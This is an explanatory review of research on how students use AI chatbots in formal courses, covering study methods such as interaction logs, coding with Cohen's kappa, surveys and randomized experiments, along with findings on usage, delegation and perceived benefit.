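# How students respond to AI chatbots in formal courses: use, trust, reliance and learning

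## What is studied, and how

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Students in schools and universities use chatbots to explain a lecture, check an answer, debug a program or draft an essay. Researchers in education, computing and economics study what students ask, whether they believe the replies, what they do with them, and how much they know when they no longer have access to the chatbot.

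The answers depend on which chatbot the student uses. For example, a beginner learning to program in Python might write code that sets n to 1 and then prints n for as long as n is below 5. The program never stops because nothing in it increases n.

A general chatbot is an off-the-shelf product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers questions on any subject. A student might paste in a program and ask, "why won't this stop?" The chatbot would reply that the loop never changes the variable n, add the missing line and print the whole corrected program, ready to copy.

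A course chatbot comes from the course and usually draws on its materials. It might answer the same question with "Your loop never updates its counter. Your lecturer covers this in week 3, slide 14," and give an example in the slide's notation.

A coaching chatbot, which gives hints and questions instead of finished answers, replies, "What is n after the first time round?" The student types "1". The chatbot asks, "And after the second?" The student looks again, types "still 1", and may then see the problem.

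These kinds overlap. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python tutor for business students in Austria that is both a course chatbot and a coaching one. For each question, the software finds relevant passages in the lecture slides and assignments and passes them to the language model, which has standing instructions to give hints and never a complete solution. Chatbots of different kinds often differ only in their instructions. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compares four chatbots built on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They differed only in whether their instructions called for brief direct help or for questions alone, and in whether they received the problem and the student's code.

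Computers tutored students long before chatbots. "Cognitive tutors", in use in American schools by the early 2000s, set problems, estimated which skills a pupil had mastered and gave hints in stages, and a pupil who kept asking eventually got the answer. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 in short, scheduled glances and saw 24% of them at least once clicking rapidly through hints, or entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until an answer was accepted. They called this "gaming the system". *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) notes that earlier work has repeatedly tied it to weaker learning. These tutors were expensive to make and could help only with problems their designers had built in. After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, any student with a browser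 could get a finished answer to almost any assignment without clicking through hints.

### Logs, and how researchers sort them

An interaction log records what a student typed and what the chatbot replied. A university that runs its own chatbot can collect logs on a scale that few surveys reach. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel, 2026) examined a month's use of Syntea, the course chatbot of a German university, among 76,485 distance students. Activity peaked at about eleven in the morning and dropped at weekends. The logs could not show why 32,450 students never used Syntea that month. Some courses do not offer it, some students were probably writing a thesis or on holiday, and some may dislike AI.

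When students use a general chatbot, the company holds the records of their conversations, so researchers have to ask the students for them. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates shared their entire account histories for $10 each. To protect the students, the researchers collected no demographic details and kept no link between each history and the student it came from, so nobody can compare the conversations with the students' grades.

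Logs also miss students' use of other chatbots. In the experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, 20 of 132 students said in a survey that they had used another chatbot during the tasks, which the platform's logs did not record. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), about half of the participating professors described uneven or disappointing use of the chatbots they had built, and one explained that students used their own tools for weekly assignments. Even for the chatbot they cover, logs don't show whether a student read a reply, copied it or closed the window, which is one reason to look at the submitted work as well.

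To analyze thousands of messages, researchers sort them into categories, which they call coding. For *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,782 of the 10,632 logged interactions from a Python course in Japan. Two researchers first read 800 interactions together and drafted categories, such as asking for code, asking whether code is right, and asking what an error message means. Each then coded another 150 alone, and they settled their differences with the course's instructors. Next, both separately coded the same 334 interactions to measure how far they agreed, before coding the remaining 2,448.

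Counting how often two coders agree flatters them, since they would sometimes agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* defines as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

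Kappa corrects the agreement between two coders for the agreement expected by chance, so it can be low even when they agree on most items. Suppose two coders sort 100 messages into "wants an explanation" and "wants the work done", and agree on 86. If each puts 50 messages in each category, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If each puts 90 in the first category, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. *What the submission does not show* (2026), a study of students' mathematical work with chatbots, shows a smaller effect of this kind. Its two coders agreed on 87% of prompt types (kappa 0.81) and on 85% of the ways students used the chatbot's output in their solutions (kappa 0.70). The second kappa fell further than the percentage because one category, minor revisions,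 contained 66% of the submissions.

Standards for judging kappa vary. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) used a language model to code messages, checked 287 of them against a human expert's coding, and reported a kappa of 0.78 as "substantial" agreement. On the stricter scale described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, the same number counts as moderate. Agreement between human coders can be lower. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), three experts sorting students' questions reached only 0.47 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, while eleven language-model raters reached 0.53 on the same questions. The models may still be wrong, since they may share a mistake. But these scores suggest that the categories are blurry, and that a reported share of, say, 43% for one type of question is approximate.

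### Asking the students

Surveys cost little and can cover things that logs don't record, such as why a student opened the chatbot and whether the answer seemed trustworthy, but students may not answer truthfully. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 Chicago undergraduates about AI use, and 60% said that they used it while 90% said that the average student did. These figures should be close, since both describe the same student body. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* attributes the gap to social desirability bias, the habit of giving answers that make one look good, even anonymously. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the researchers also say that students may overestimate how much others use chatbots because the tools are so visible on campus. The two percentages alone don't show how much each explanation contributes.

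Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with a "list experiment" as with direct questions. In a list experiment, a random half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.7, about 20% of students must have done the sensitive thing, though no individual has admitted to it. Denise Pope, who runs student surveys at Stanford University, is less worried about anonymous questionnaires. Pope's team asks about specific acts instead of "cheating", then takes the results to focus groups, where students tend to say the numbers look right or, if anything, low.

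Interviews provide more detail about far fewer people. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) studied shame and guilt about AI use, which lead people to hide what they do. They trained undergraduates to interview 19 fellow students, so that nobody had to admit AI use to a professor, and avoided asking directly about particular emotions. Some researchers base the interview on records of AI use. For *Relying on LLMs* (2026), 16 students went through their recent chat histories with the interviewer. Interviews also miss students who decline to take part. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of the surveyed students admitted using AI-generated code to cheat, but only one of the 15 invited to an interview accepted.

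### Selection and random assignment

Course records, meaning grades, exam marks and submissions, are the least subjective source but the easiest to misread. Sometimes researchers cannot link them to other data. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), for example, the university's anonymization procedure kept researchers from matching survey answers to exam results. Where the data can be linked, the larger problem is selection. Students who choose to use a chatbot already differ from those who do not, so a difference in their grades may not be an effect of the chatbot.

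*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) examines chatbot use in a course on mathematical proof. Students who used the course chatbot more tended to score lower on the next exam. But students with less confidence in their own ability also used it more. Among students with the same mark on the previous midterm, each extra point on the confidence scale was associated with 39% fewer messages. The correlation between use and exam scores could therefore mean that the chatbot held students back, that struggling students used it more, or both.

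One remedy is to compare students who started at a similar level. Baker and colleagues found that the eight pupils who gamed the old tutor most averaged 44% on the final test, against 78% for those who never did. But those eight had also averaged 8% on the pre-test, against 49% for those who never gamed. The researchers therefore compared them with the 24 pupils who never gamed and had started just as low, who averaged 68% on the final test. Most of the gap remained, although with only eight heavy gamers it could still be due to chance. This kind of matching accounts only for differences that researchers measured.

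If students are randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, the two groups should be alike on average in ability, confidence and everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the chatbot.

### One experiment, step by step

Contractor and Reyes (2026) combined most of these instruments in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, came to a computer lab to take part. The posters advertised "a study on learning" and didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts. Two labs ran at the same time, and in each time slot one was randomly chosen to allow AI.

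Each student got one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and took a five-question test of what they already knew about it. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. In one lab, every computer had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on the screen. In the other, students were not allowed to use AI but could use Google instead. Both groups could use Wikipedia and the college library's website, and two proctors per lab watched for rule-breaking.

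Afterwards everyone filled in a survey on how they had spent the time and whether they had enjoyed it, and took a five-question test without the chatbot. About a week later, 205 of them came back to answer ten more questions and write a second essay on the same topic, again without it. Nobody had told them to expect more tests. Graders with a master's degree or doctorate scored the essays without knowing who had used AI.

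The logs show what students did with the chatbot, which the tests cannot. A research assistant read each conversation and noted whether ChatGPT had explained things, written the essay, or both. The draw determined who could use ChatGPT, but students chose how to use it, so comparing those who asked for explanations with those who asked for an essay gives weaker evidence than comparing the labs. The comparison between labs also counts everyone in the AI lab, including those who ignored ChatGPT. This dilutes the measured effect of using it but keeps the groups comparable.

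Two design choices limit how far the experiment's results apply to homework. Students worked for a fixed time, whereas at home they can stop once the chatbot has finished the task. They also used a general chatbot, which Contractor and Reyes chose because many earlier experiments tested customized systems that students seldom meet outside a study.

Tests of different lengths have different scales, so researchers convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a group's scores are. If an exam has an average of 60 and an SD of 10, roughly two thirds of students score between 50 and 70. If the chatbot group averages 62, the effect is 2 / 10 = 0.2 SD. On a 20-point quiz with an SD of 4, the same effect would be 0.8 points. In a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it. Contractor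 and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials in education whose median effect was 0.10 SD. The same gain in points looks bigger when students' scores are close together, because the SD is smaller.

### Dates and models

Publication dates in this field are a poor guide to which chatbot versions students used. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzes conversations with ChatGPT-4 from autumn 2023. The Syntea logs that Schaaff and colleagues published in July 2026 come from February 2025, when the chatbot ran on versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some of the chat histories in *Relying on LLMs* involved the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

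The model matters because a weaker one makes more mistakes, which gives students more reason to check its answers and less chance of handing over a whole assignment. Students' familiarity with chatbots also changes. In the Japanese course that Ma and colleagues followed, about 5% of the 2023 intake called themselves highly familiar with generative AI, compared with 60% of the 2025 intake. So a 2023 figure for how often students accepted wrong answers describes students with little experience using a chatbot that has since improved. Evidence on what happens to people who let a machine write their essay may stay relevant for longer, but the experiment would have to be repeated with a newer model to find out.

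## Use: what students ask chatbots for

### Access, trying and regular use

Surveys can count students as chatbot users whether they have access to one, have tried it once or open it several times a week. In summer 2025 the University of South Florida added a course chatbot to the online pages of six computing courses, giving all 311 enrolled students access. *Evaluating a Course-Specific AI Companion in Undergraduate Computing Courses* (Topsakal, Wang and colleagues) reports that 139 of them answered a survey at the end of term, and 62 had used the chatbot three times or more. That is 45% of those who answered and 20% of those enrolled, although some of the 172 who did not answer may also have been regular users. The finding that 81% of students would recommend the chatbot is based only on these 62, because the analysis excluded students who had used it fewer than three times.

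Chatbot use also varies widely between courses. Gao, AlRabah and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Chatbots to Foster the Entrepreneurial Mindset in Engineering Education*, logged a semester's use of a chatbot in four engineering courses in autumn 2025. The 126 students in a parallel programming course had 2,672 of the 3,187 exchanges, about 21 per student. The 472 students in a database course had 167, about one for every three students.

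Lack of access rarely keeps students from using general chatbots, and the share counted as users depends mostly on how much use a survey requires. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed students between December 2024 and February 2025 at the college where they later ran their experiment. Of the 634 students whose answers they analyzed, 83% had used generative AI during the semester. But 24% had used it only a few times that semester, 22% used it a few times a month, and 37% used it at least a few times a week, including 11% who used it daily or almost daily.

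The threshold for counting a student as a user can also change how groups compare. Students with below-median first-year grades were slightly more likely than the rest to have used AI at all (87% against 81%), but that difference could be due to chance. They were also more likely to have used it at least a few times a month (69% against 54%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

A few months later, the student newspaper at Middlebury asked how often students used AI in their classes, and 85% reported some use. Contractor and Reyes had found 83%, and they take the similarity as a sign that survey design made little difference. Both figures count any use at all, so the similarity is weak evidence of how many students use AI regularly.

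*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in a British survey had used AI in at least one way that academic year. A polling company conducted the survey in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The wording of the question broadened what counted as AI use, because the list of ways included Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. A student could therefore be counted in the 95% without ever having messaged a chatbot.

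Only 56% of students ticked "generating text", for which the questionnaire gave ChatGPT as the example. Yet in answer to another question, 94% said they had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, and 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts. An assistant generates text when it explains a concept, so many students must have taken "generating text" to mean producing something to hand in. The two questions also cover different periods. The one about assessed work covered any past use, so the 94% would include a student who had one concept explained in first year and never used AI again.

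Asked the same question about assessed work, 49% of students said they used AI to summarize an article, and 25% said they edited AI-generated text before including it. The share who put AI text directly into their work was 12%, up from 3% two years earlier. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that some courses now encourage or require AI in assessments, so not all of this is cheating.

When asked how often they used AI to find or understand sources such as textbooks and lecture notes, 18% of respondents said daily, 53% said weekly, and 13% said they mostly used traditional sources and rarely AI.

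Chinese students report heavier use. The newspaper *China Youth Daily* collected 1,032 valid questionnaires (刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026, *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”*, roughly "Over 90% of students surveyed use AI as an all-round study companion"). Of the respondents, 98.55% used AI tools in their studies. About 47% did so nearly every day and another 35% three to five times a week. In total, 82% used them three times a week or more, compared with 37% at a few times a week in the Middlebury survey. But the surveys were at least sixteen months apart, and 刘 and colleagues do not explain how the newspaper found its respondents, so the gap may have little to do with the country.

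The most common purpose in the Chinese survey was help with homework (65%), followed by course learning such as tidying notes and working through difficult points (62%). The newspaper also asked how far students took over what the AI produced:

- 25% used it only for ideas and did all the core work themselves.
- 36% had it gather material and wrote the core themselves.
- 27% had it write a first draft, which they then revised heavily.
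- 10% used its text after small changes.
- 2% used its text almost unchanged.

The last two groups together make up 11%, close to the 12% in Britain who had put AI text directly into assessed work, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The Chinese question was about students' usual practice when studying, while the British one was about anything they had ever done in assessed work. A student who once pasted in a single AI paragraph but otherwise uses chatbots for ideas would be counted in the British 12% and the Chinese 25%.

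There is little evidence on how use varies with social background. HEPI compared students by social grade, a British classification based on the occupation of a household's main earner. Among students from professional, managerial and other white-collar homes, 59% used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of students whose main earner did manual work or had no job. About 20% of the first group used it to write code and to analyze data, compared with 13% of the second. The other uses listed showed no significant gap. Stephenson and Armstrong doubt that cost is always the reason, since ChatGPT has a free version, but they do not settle on a cause. The Chinese article does not break down its results by family background. At Middlebury, the largest differences were between subjects, from 87% in the natural sciences to 54% in literature.

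### Help to understand and help to finish

Two students who both use a chatbot every day may want different things from it. Researchers on learning have long divided help-seeking, which means asking for help with schoolwork, by its purpose. A student who asks "why does a price cap below the market price cause a shortage?" wants to understand, and could then answer the next such question alone. Educational psychologists call this instrumental help-seeking, or help-seeking for understanding. A student who types "answer question 4" wants the task finished, which they call executive help-seeking, or help-seeking for answers. Delegation, where the chatbot produces the work itself, is the extreme form of help-seeking for answers.

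Contractor and Reyes draw a related distinction between *augmentation*, in which the AI works with the student, and *automation*, in which it does the work for the student. To classify ten academic tasks this way, they asked college instructors and undergraduates outside Middlebury to rate each one. Most raters put explaining concepts under augmentation and summarizing texts under automation. These were also the two most common uses at Middlebury, where 85% of AI users had it explain concepts and 79% had it summarize texts.

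But a rating applies to a task, and a student's purpose can vary within that task. One of the students in the *China Youth Daily* article, a literature student in Xi'an, has the chatbot condense textbook chapters into a list of likely exam terms to memorize. When she meets an unfamiliar theory, she has the chatbot break it down, then goes through the textbook to fill the gaps. Before writing an essay, she has it propose several outlines, compares them and works out her own. A survey might record all this as "uses AI to summarize and to plan", and a rater would have to guess which of these uses helped her understand.

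In their experiment, Contractor and Reyes classified the students who used ChatGPT by their conversations. Of these students, 61% only worked alongside it, 9% only had it do the work, 27% did both, and the remaining 3% went off topic. A language model's labels for the same conversations matched the human reader's 87% of the time on whether a conversation included having ChatGPT do the work.

Software for detecting AI-written text flagged 86% of the text handed in by students who had the chatbot do the work, 21% of the text from students who had only worked alongside it, and about 7% of the text written in the lab where nobody was allowed AI. Detectors make mistakes, but it is most likely that some students in the "only alongside" group asked the chatbot for an explanation and then put it into their essays.

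### What the logs contain

The most detailed public record of students' requests comes from an upper-level course on artificial intelligence at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, built a copy of ChatGPT for the course's programming assignments and logged its use in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Of 295 enrolled students, 203 agreed to take part. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. It behaved like a general chatbot because it had no course materials and no instructions to hold back answers. Students knew that their use of it would not affect their grades.

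The logs contain 16,851 student messages in 2,214 conversations, half of which were four messages long or shorter. Students sent an average of 83 messages each, but in the spring the heaviest tenth of users averaged 284 and the lightest tenth about three.

Each message received one of eight broad labels and, within it, one of 31 specific ones.

| What the message does | Specific labels include | Messages | Share |
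|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a general question | Python libraries, programming language, computer science | 5,199 | 31% |
| Asks for new code or text | write code, write English, convert | 4,336 | 26% |
| Supplies material | error message, code, assignment text | 3,028 | 18% |
| Asks about the assignment or code at hand | clarify the assignment, explain code, interpret output | 2,938 | 17% |
| Asks for a check | verify code, report or output | 647 | 4% |
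| Asks for changes to existing code or text | edit code, edit English | 418 | 2% |
| Off topic or other | greeting, thanks, chit-chat | 285 | 2% |

Students asked the chatbot 8,137 questions and made 4,754 requests for writing and editing, and McNichols and colleagues conclude that students mainly use it to ask questions. Of the writing requests, 2,534 were for code and 1,340 were for English, such as parts of the written reports.

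These shares are uncertain because people often disagreed about how to label the messages. Two people first labeled 150 messages and revised the instructions until they agreed well (kappa 0.91 on the broad labels). When two more people labeled the same messages, average agreement among the four was 0.74. It fell to 0.58 on 154 messages that had not been used to revise the instructions. GPT-4.1, which labeled the whole set, agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with one another (also 0.58). Much of the disagreement came from messages that fit several labels.

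The abstract of *The StudyChat Dataset* links questions about concepts and requests for help with code to better course results, and having the chatbot write reports to lower exam scores. The statistical evidence for these links is weak. The researchers predicted each mark from the student's earlier marks, then tested whether adding message counts improved the prediction. The total number of messages improved it significantly for one of 18 assessments. Counts by type of message, using either eight broad labels or 31 specific ones, did not improve it significantly for any, although the specific labels came close for one.

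McNichols and colleagues tested each label separately and found 20 significant links between a label and a mark. But 39 labels and 18 assessments make about 700 possible links, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 35. The true number of tests may be lower because some labels are rare, but 20 significant links are no evidence of a pattern.

When students in the autumn semester were grouped by their mix of messages, those who mainly asked about programming and concepts averaged 89 on the exams. A group of 16 who also had the chatbot write much of their English text averaged 84, and their scores varied more. The two groups had about the same assignment marks, which they earned with access to the chatbot. This pattern would be expected if students learned the material partly by writing the report. But the groups were small enough that it might also be due to chance,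 and knowing a student's group did not significantly improve the predictions.

StudyChat covers one course, so it misses what students do with a chatbot in the rest of their lives. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, with its 36 donated account histories, covers 10,536 messages between December 2022 and January 2024. Activity fell during spring break and over the summer, which suggests that most of it was for university. Two researchers read 1,882 messages to draw up five categories, and GPT-4o labeled the whole set:

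- **Information seeking**: "are tuples mutable?", or whether period cramps can cause sciatic pain.
- **Content generation**: essays, code, résumé lines, emails to professors.
- **Language use**: rewording, grammar and translation.
- **Student–ChatGPT interaction**: follow-ups, thanks, complaints such as "You're wrong, fix it immediately".
- **ChatGPT response behavior**: the chatbot's own apologies, refusals and inconsistent answers.

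Only the first three categories describe what a student wants done. The fourth describes how the conversation is going and the fifth describes the chatbot's replies, so the categories do not map onto the two kinds of help-seeking. Even the distinction between seeking information and generating content is unclear. Under the coding guide, a request to explain actor-network theory (an approach in sociology) counts as information seeking, while a request to explain the chain rule in calculus counts as content generation.

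The same study looked for requests that predict continued use. In one analysis, students used ChatGPT less in the weeks after it gave unintended or inconsistent answers. In another, students who got such answers more often kept using ChatGPT longer. Both can be true if students get annoyed for a week and then come back. But the second analysis fits 23 predictors to 34 students, far too many for that sample, and it estimates that several kinds of request cut the risk of giving up by 97% or more. It is therefore weak evidence, at best, that code writing, multiple-choice questions and job applications keep students coming back.

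Groher and colleagues studied an Austrian Python tutor, a chatbot meant to withhold solutions, which 39 students used for four weeks. Two thirds of the students were new to programming. The researchers combined related messages into 304 requests and sorted these into twelve categories. Students most often asked the tutor to explain a concept (61 requests), followed by asking it to implement the solution (47). In a survey afterwards, students agreed on average that the tutor had got them to think and experiment more actively. The survey answers alone would not have revealed how often they asked for solutions.

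The requests fall into four groups by purpose. In about 37%, students want to understand concepts, examples, existing code, the task or the course material. In about 15%, they want the work done for them. Another 9% are unrelated or unclassifiable. The remaining 39%, the largest group, could be seeking either understanding or finished work. These are "how do I" questions, requests about errors, bare code, and follow-ups like "Yes please". The count excludes requests that students sent after switching on the option that showed the tutor their exercise and code, and those may well have been the closest to the homework.

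### One conversation, coded

Suppose a student has to write a Python function that counts the capitalized words in a sentence. The student first asks a general chatbot what `split()` does. In the StudyChat scheme, this is a general question, and the student is seeking help to understand. The chatbot explains that `split()` cuts a sentence into a list of words. The student then asks how to check whether a word starts with a capital letter, which is another general question with the same purpose.

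After reading the reply, the student types "ok just write the function". This is a request for code, and its purpose is to get an answer. The chatbot writes the whole function. The student then asks why the code skips empty words, which is a question about the code at hand. Its purpose is again understanding, though now of the chatbot's work. Next, the student pastes an error message with no comment, which counts as supplying material under the scheme. The student applies a fix, pastes the result and asks "is it right now?", which is a request for a check. The last message, "thanks", is off topic.

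Only one of the student's seven messages asked for code, and three were questions, but the chatbot wrote the assignment. Shares of messages make delegation look smaller than it is, because an explanation usually takes several messages and a finished answer takes one. The 26% of StudyChat messages that ask for writing could therefore represent much more than 26% of the work. Labelling the whole conversation, as the research assistant in the Middlebury experiment did, would classify it as mixed, which is fairer but loses the order of events. A student who tries to understand, gets stuck and asks for the code would get the same label as one who takes the code first and asks about it afterwards.

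### What students report and what the logs record

The experiment by Contractor and Reyes is useful because it has both survey answers and logs from the same students doing the same task, which is rare. About a week after the essay, students answered a questionnaire about what they had used AI for. The figures are shares of all students in the lab that allowed AI.

| Use | Students' own report | Logs |
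|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

The laboratory setting largely rules out the explanation that students had done the work with another tool. They had put their phones away, and almost none reported using a chatbot other than ChatGPT.

Contractor and Reyes interpret the gap between students' reports and the logs as underreporting of text generation. The proportions support this interpretation, since students reported about four fifths of the use for explanations found in the logs but only about three fifths of the use for drafting and editing. Embarrassment would produce that pattern, even where the rules openly allowed AI.

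A wish to hide some uses cannot fully explain the underreporting, because students also underreported having concepts explained, which nobody needs to hide. Some students had probably forgotten what they used it for after a week. Around 70% of students in the AI lab sent ChatGPT at least one message, while about 60% said that they had used AI. Those who forgot or denied using it could not report any specific use, which lowers the reported figures in every row of the table.

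Students and researchers may also count different things. In the logs, many messages fell under "other", which included replies like "yes" and "sure", searches for synonyms, and off-topic questions. Contractor and Reyes note that students would hardly think of these as separate uses of AI in a survey. Similarly, a student who asked ChatGPT for one opening sentence and wrote the rest may honestly answer that it did not draft the essay, even though the log contains a request to draft.

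Finally, language models sorted the logged messages by purpose, and they make mistakes. If they wrongly found a drafting request in the conversations of one in ten students who had used ChatGPT without making one, that would account for about 5 points of the 12-point gap in the drafting row, since only about 70% of the lab used ChatGPT at all. Nothing suggests an error rate that high in one direction, but sorting errors may explain a small part of the gap.

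Students' self-reports were accurate about the order of uses, with explaining well ahead of drafting, but less accurate about how much work students delegated. In HEPI's survey, 12% of British students said they had put AI text directly into assessed work, and the true share is more likely to be above 12% than below it. It would be wrong to scale that figure up by the Middlebury ratio, because HEPI's respondents answered a different question under different conditions.

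### Hard cases

Some students paste in an exercise and add nothing. StudyChat labels this as supplying material, along with bare code and bare error messages, and the label deliberately leaves the student's intention open. The guide for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* classifies a pasted multiple-choice question as content generation, as if the student had asked for an answer. With a general chatbot, that is a fair guess about the effect, since the chatbot will normally solve whatever it receives. A coaching chatbot replies to the same paste with a hint, though the student's intention may be the same, or the student may hardly have one. Groher and colleagues, who counted 31 messages of code with no question, think that students expect the chatbot to work out what they want.

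In StudyChat, 28% of messages ask for writing or editing, and another 22% supply material or ask for a check. The share of messages seeking answers is between 28% and 50%, depending on how many of the second group are counted. That range is wide enough to change the overall picture.

Requests to check a student's own answer are harder to classify, because the student may want either to understand the work or just to get the right answer, and often only the next message shows which. A student who follows up with "where did I go wrong?" wants an explanation, while one who writes "fix it" wants the answer. A student who keeps changing one number and asking again is using the chatbot as an answer key, much as some pupils gamed earlier tutoring software. Exams also require students to check their own work, so a student who always leaves checking to the chatbot is handing over part of the work,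 even without asking for any code. Explicit requests for a check make up only 4% of messages in StudyChat, though some students who pasted in code surely wanted it checked too.

Logs also miss the work that students do in a second chatbot, and much of that work is probably delegation. A student who wants an explanation can get it from the course's tutor, but one who wants a finished program and knows the tutor will refuse can open ChatGPT instead, so the tutor's log undercounts delegation. The undercount should be largest for the chatbots that refuse most firmly. A log full of thoughtful questions to a coaching chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how its students work in general. Most of the students in Groher and colleagues' study had experience with ChatGPT or a similar tool. The log shows 47 requests for a full implementation, but not how many students went straight to another chatbot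 for one.

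## Perceived benefit: what students think chatbots do for them

Surveys of what students think about chatbots often mix three judgements: that the chatbot is useful, that it is pleasant to work with, and that it taught them something. Suppose a student gets a chatbot to write most of a programming assignment. She may find it useful because the program works and she finished quickly, and pleasant to work with because it replied at once and she didn't feel stupid asking. But she may also know that she still couldn't write the program herself, so her perceived learning (how much she believes she has learned) is low even though her opinion of the chatbot is high.

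In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 88% of the students who used AI called it somewhat or very helpful for the learning task. Students in the lab that allowed AI also rated their enjoyment of the task 0.58 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than students in the other lab, who averaged 5.22. A difference that large would arise by chance about six times in a hundred. But students in the AI lab did not feel noticeably more skilled or effective than those in the other lab, and they rated their knowledge of the topic no higher.

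### What acceptance questionnaires measure

Many surveys of students' opinions build on the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people adopt new technology. Its two main factors are perceived usefulness, the belief that a system will improve one's performance, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it will take little effort.

Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, gave a longer version to undergraduates at a large American public university and analyzed 229 responses. Students rated 24 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with four statements each on usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, trust, the influence of other people, and the intention to use chatbots. Two of the usefulness statements were about whether a chatbot is useful while learning, and the other two were about whether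 it gives valuable support when needed and whether it makes learning less frustrating. The enjoyment statements were about whether it makes learning interesting, engaging and enjoyable. None of these eight statements was about whether students had learned anything.

The questionnaire predicts students' intention to use chatbots well. Its other five scales together accounted for 70% of the differences between students in that intention, and usefulness was the strongest direct predictor. But a student can intend to keep using a chatbot because it explains things clearly or because it does the homework. Pitts and Motamedi point this out, and add that they did not measure learning. A student who only pastes in exercises and copies the answers could honestly give every statement the top mark.

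The scales also overlap. Usefulness scores had a correlation of 0.76 with enjoyment and 0.83 with trust, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On a second measure of overlap, usefulness and trust scored 0.904. Researchers start to doubt that two scales measure different things at about 0.90. Students' ratings of usefulness probably partly reflect a general good opinion of chatbots.

Very small satisfaction surveys are also imprecise, and their respondents may not be typical. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) offered a course chatbot to 41 master's students taking machine learning at Abertay University in Scotland. Eight answered the survey, and five of those eight had used LEA only once or twice all term. All eight were satisfied and agreed that it had helped them understand the course better. Even if they had been picked at random, eight out of eight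 would be compatible with a true satisfaction rate as low as about 63%. But these students chose to reply, and the 33 who didn't may have been less satisfied.

The survey also included reversed statements, which a satisfied student should reject. Three of the eight respondents agreed both that LEA helped them learn and that they would have learned as much without it. The same three agreed both that they trusted its information and that they did not. Rumble and colleagues interpret this as a habit of agreeing with every statement. One respondent reported a fault in the quiz feature so severe that it prevented meaningful use, yet all eight agreed that the quiz was useful for testing their knowledge. Rumble and colleagues rightly present the survey as a first pilot and draw no conclusions about learning from it. Without the reversed statements, the unanimous results would have looked more convincing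 than they are.

The 2026 paper *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* argues that students may be more satisfied with chatbots that teach them less. It describes a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which smooth conversation and instant answers win high ratings because they remove the struggle that makes people learn. The argument rests on older findings in psychology that people tend to mistake material that reads easily for material they know, and to prefer comfortable study methods to effective ones. These findings make the inversion plausible, but it doesn't always occur. In the Middlebury experiment, students with AI enjoyed the task more and also did better on the test afterwards.

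### The range of opinion

Stephenson and Armstrong asked British undergraduates how generative AI had affected their student experience. Of these students, 49% said it had made the experience better, 16% said worse, and 35% saw no significant effect. Most of the positive answers were mild, with 40% choosing "somewhat better" and 9% "significantly better".

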